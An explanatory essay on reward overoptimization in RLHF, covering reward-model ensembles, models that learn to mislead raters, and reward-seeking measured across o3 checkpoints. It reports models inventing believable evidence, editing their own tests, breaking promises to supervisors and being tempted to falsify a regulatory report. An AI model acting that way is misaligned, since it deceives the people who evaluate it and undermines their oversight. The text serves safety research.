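With flipped labels, all three combinations improved final best-of-n quality by about 75% over a single reward model. The two cautious combinations showed no overoptimization even with 12,500 answers per question, but the plain mean did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no visible loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

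Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preferences and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

On ordinary test comparisons, all the reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. They disagreed much more about the answers that optimization produced. When two reward models with separate pretraining picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. That diversity helped when the models were combined in an ensemble. In a summarization task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared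 pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

Some errors persisted even with separate pretraining. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, versus 8% of answers in the comparison data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so raters had shown no preference for them. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and increased copying from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

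An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. The table below compares four ways of combining five scores. The last is a formula that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive for cautious training:

combined score = −τ ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

Here r is a member's score and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large τ gives the mean score and a very small τ gives the lowest, so the formula becomes more conservative as the KL penalty weakens. For values in between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

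| Way of combining | One member overrates it (3, 3, 3, 3, 8) | Sound answer (all 3.5) | All members overrate it (all 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Hahami and colleagues, τ = 1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The three cautious rules rank the sound answer above the one that a single member overrates, but none of them lowers the score of the answer that every member overrates.

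Adding more members doesn't help much either when their errors are correlated. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of k members has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. In the best-of-1,000 example, five members with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 2.29 to 2.96. With a correlation of 0.6, five members would raise it only to 2.50, and an unlimited number only to 2.56.

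This may explain why the two ensemble experiments reached such different conclusions. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which left no pattern for every member to learn. They also treated the gold model's score as the truth, so any bias it shared with the smaller models didn't count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases near the training data, while optimization pushes the policy far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suggest methods that measure distance from the data directly, and cite Chu and Ghahramani's GP as one. A GP does become uncertain far from its data, but not if the network below it gives different answers the same features, as with the two medical doses.

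Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies how the errors of different judges vary together and doesn't recommend taking the plain mean of their scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where the ensemble disagrees and where human raters disagree, but discounting for rater disagreement doesn't help with mistakes the raters agree on. Caution can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models that had stayed closer to their starting point in an early stage of training exploited the reward more when training continued on their own new answers.

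### When the rater can't see the flaw

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program.

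For the questions, they trained one version of the model against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes by users of a public chatbot site. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They meant this to imitate their raters, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot study.

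Then 35 people with experience of reading and question answering had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
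| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. They weren't careless, since they used the full three minutes on the arguments before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

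The trained model had become better at making wrong answers look right. Before RLHF, it sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which raters easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence included believable statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests, and faulty programs often passed every test a student wrote.

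The models are small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. The programming reward was deliberately weak, so that part of the experiment shows what happens when the reward closely copies the raters' shortcuts. But nobody trained the models to deceive, and the reward for the general version came from a widely used source of human preferences.

Asking more raters would not have solved this. If each rater's judgment contains a shared bias b and an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average of m judgments is still off by b, and only the random part shrinks, to σ/√m. The approval rates for wrong answers with the task-specific reward show how much this matters. Assume that every wrong answer fools each rater with the same probability, independently of the others, and take a majority vote of nine:

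| | One rater approves a wrong answer | Majority of nine approves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 41% | 29% |
| After RLHF | 65% | 83% |

Before RLHF, a majority vote corrects some individual raters' mistakes. After RLHF, most raters misjudge the typical wrong answer, so the vote makes the result worse while their agreement makes it look more reliable. The exact figures would differ in practice, because some answers fool nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. A consistency check has the same weakness, as in the example of the artist who couldn't see the back of the wheel.

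Wen and colleagues also tried to catch their model's wrong programs with a detector based on the model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs.

### A system that models its judge

An exoskeleton has no model of the person judging it, so it will reproduce a gait its wearer liked whether or not anyone is asking for feedback. A language model, however, has been trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and test language models, and it may use that knowledge to work out what will score highly.

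In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Alexander Meinke (2026) of the safety organization Apollo Research distinguishes *reward hacking* from *reward-seeking*, which people often confuse. Meinke defines reward hacking as getting a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but doesn't because it expects a grader to notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

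Behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. Generate thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
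2. Generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on it.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, and measure how much their behaviour differs.

The second party is necessary because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader to please users. Simply stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't work well, since a capable model may recognize the test.

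The researchers applied the method to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 only for capability, not safety. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
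| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. In both columns, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late checkpoint mostly did what the grader rewarded. Without any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, produced similar results.

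Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, while their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers then tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning until it cheated by editing the tests for its own code. On one coding choice, this version shifted 86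 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The same kind of training raised the shift in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Either Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking or the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

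Some training runs may produce more reward-seeking than others because their environments are more varied. A trick that works in one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. If developers spread 10,000 training episodes over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward in about 100 episodes, while modelling the grader can earn it in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy mathematical model, finds that enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Varied training also makes a model generally useful, so developers can't simply avoid it.

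Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework. It splits changes in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that cause them, so that developers could find and remove the pressure behind an unwanted trait.

Reward-seeking undermines PBO's main safeguard, which is to retest the chosen setting. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and 13% when it believed the opposite. A model of this kind will usually pass a test that looks like a test of honesty, and repeating the test will make the result more precise without correcting the bias.

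### Fresh labels, help for raters and other measures

Developers can collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model, so that it learns about the answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold score is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

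With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 20, one long round gives a gain of 2.0, and four shorter ones give a total of 10.3. This estimate is optimistic, because α and β may not stay constant and the formula must fail for very short rounds. But the advantage of shorter rounds is consistent with Google DeepMind's result, in which frequent updates accounted for much of the saving in labels.

Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own mistakes. A rater who believed an invented statistic in the first round will probably believe a similar one in the fourth, and the new label will train the reward model to score invented statistics highly.

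Raters therefore need help to see the flaws. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help: splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having another model criticize the answer, and having two models debate it. They note that most studies of these methods hadn't checked whether the methods work on subtle, misleading errors. Their own programming results suggest that better test cases could help a lot. In one example, the trained model's faulty program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The rater needed harder tests rather than simply more tests, since three drawn at random from the dataset would have had about a 2% chance of missing the fault.

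The remaining option is to rely less on preference. When Wen and colleagues trained the same kind of model on whether its outputs were correct, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. Measured outcomes can also restrict the choices made by preference, as with the stimulation profiles for stroke patients. But advice and policy analysis may have no correct answer to check against, or none known in time.

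An automatic measure removes the raters' biases but has faults of its own. The models that learned to edit their tests were trained on automatic tests, not human preferences. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, since a sudden rise in sensitivity to the grader could reveal that the grader has started rewarding something the developers didn't intend. They haven't yet shown that this works.

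Developers can also keep one measure out of training and use it only to decide when to stop. This works best if they consult it rarely. If they compare 1,000 checkpoints and release the one that does best on the held-out measure, they are again picking the highest of 1,000 imperfect scores.
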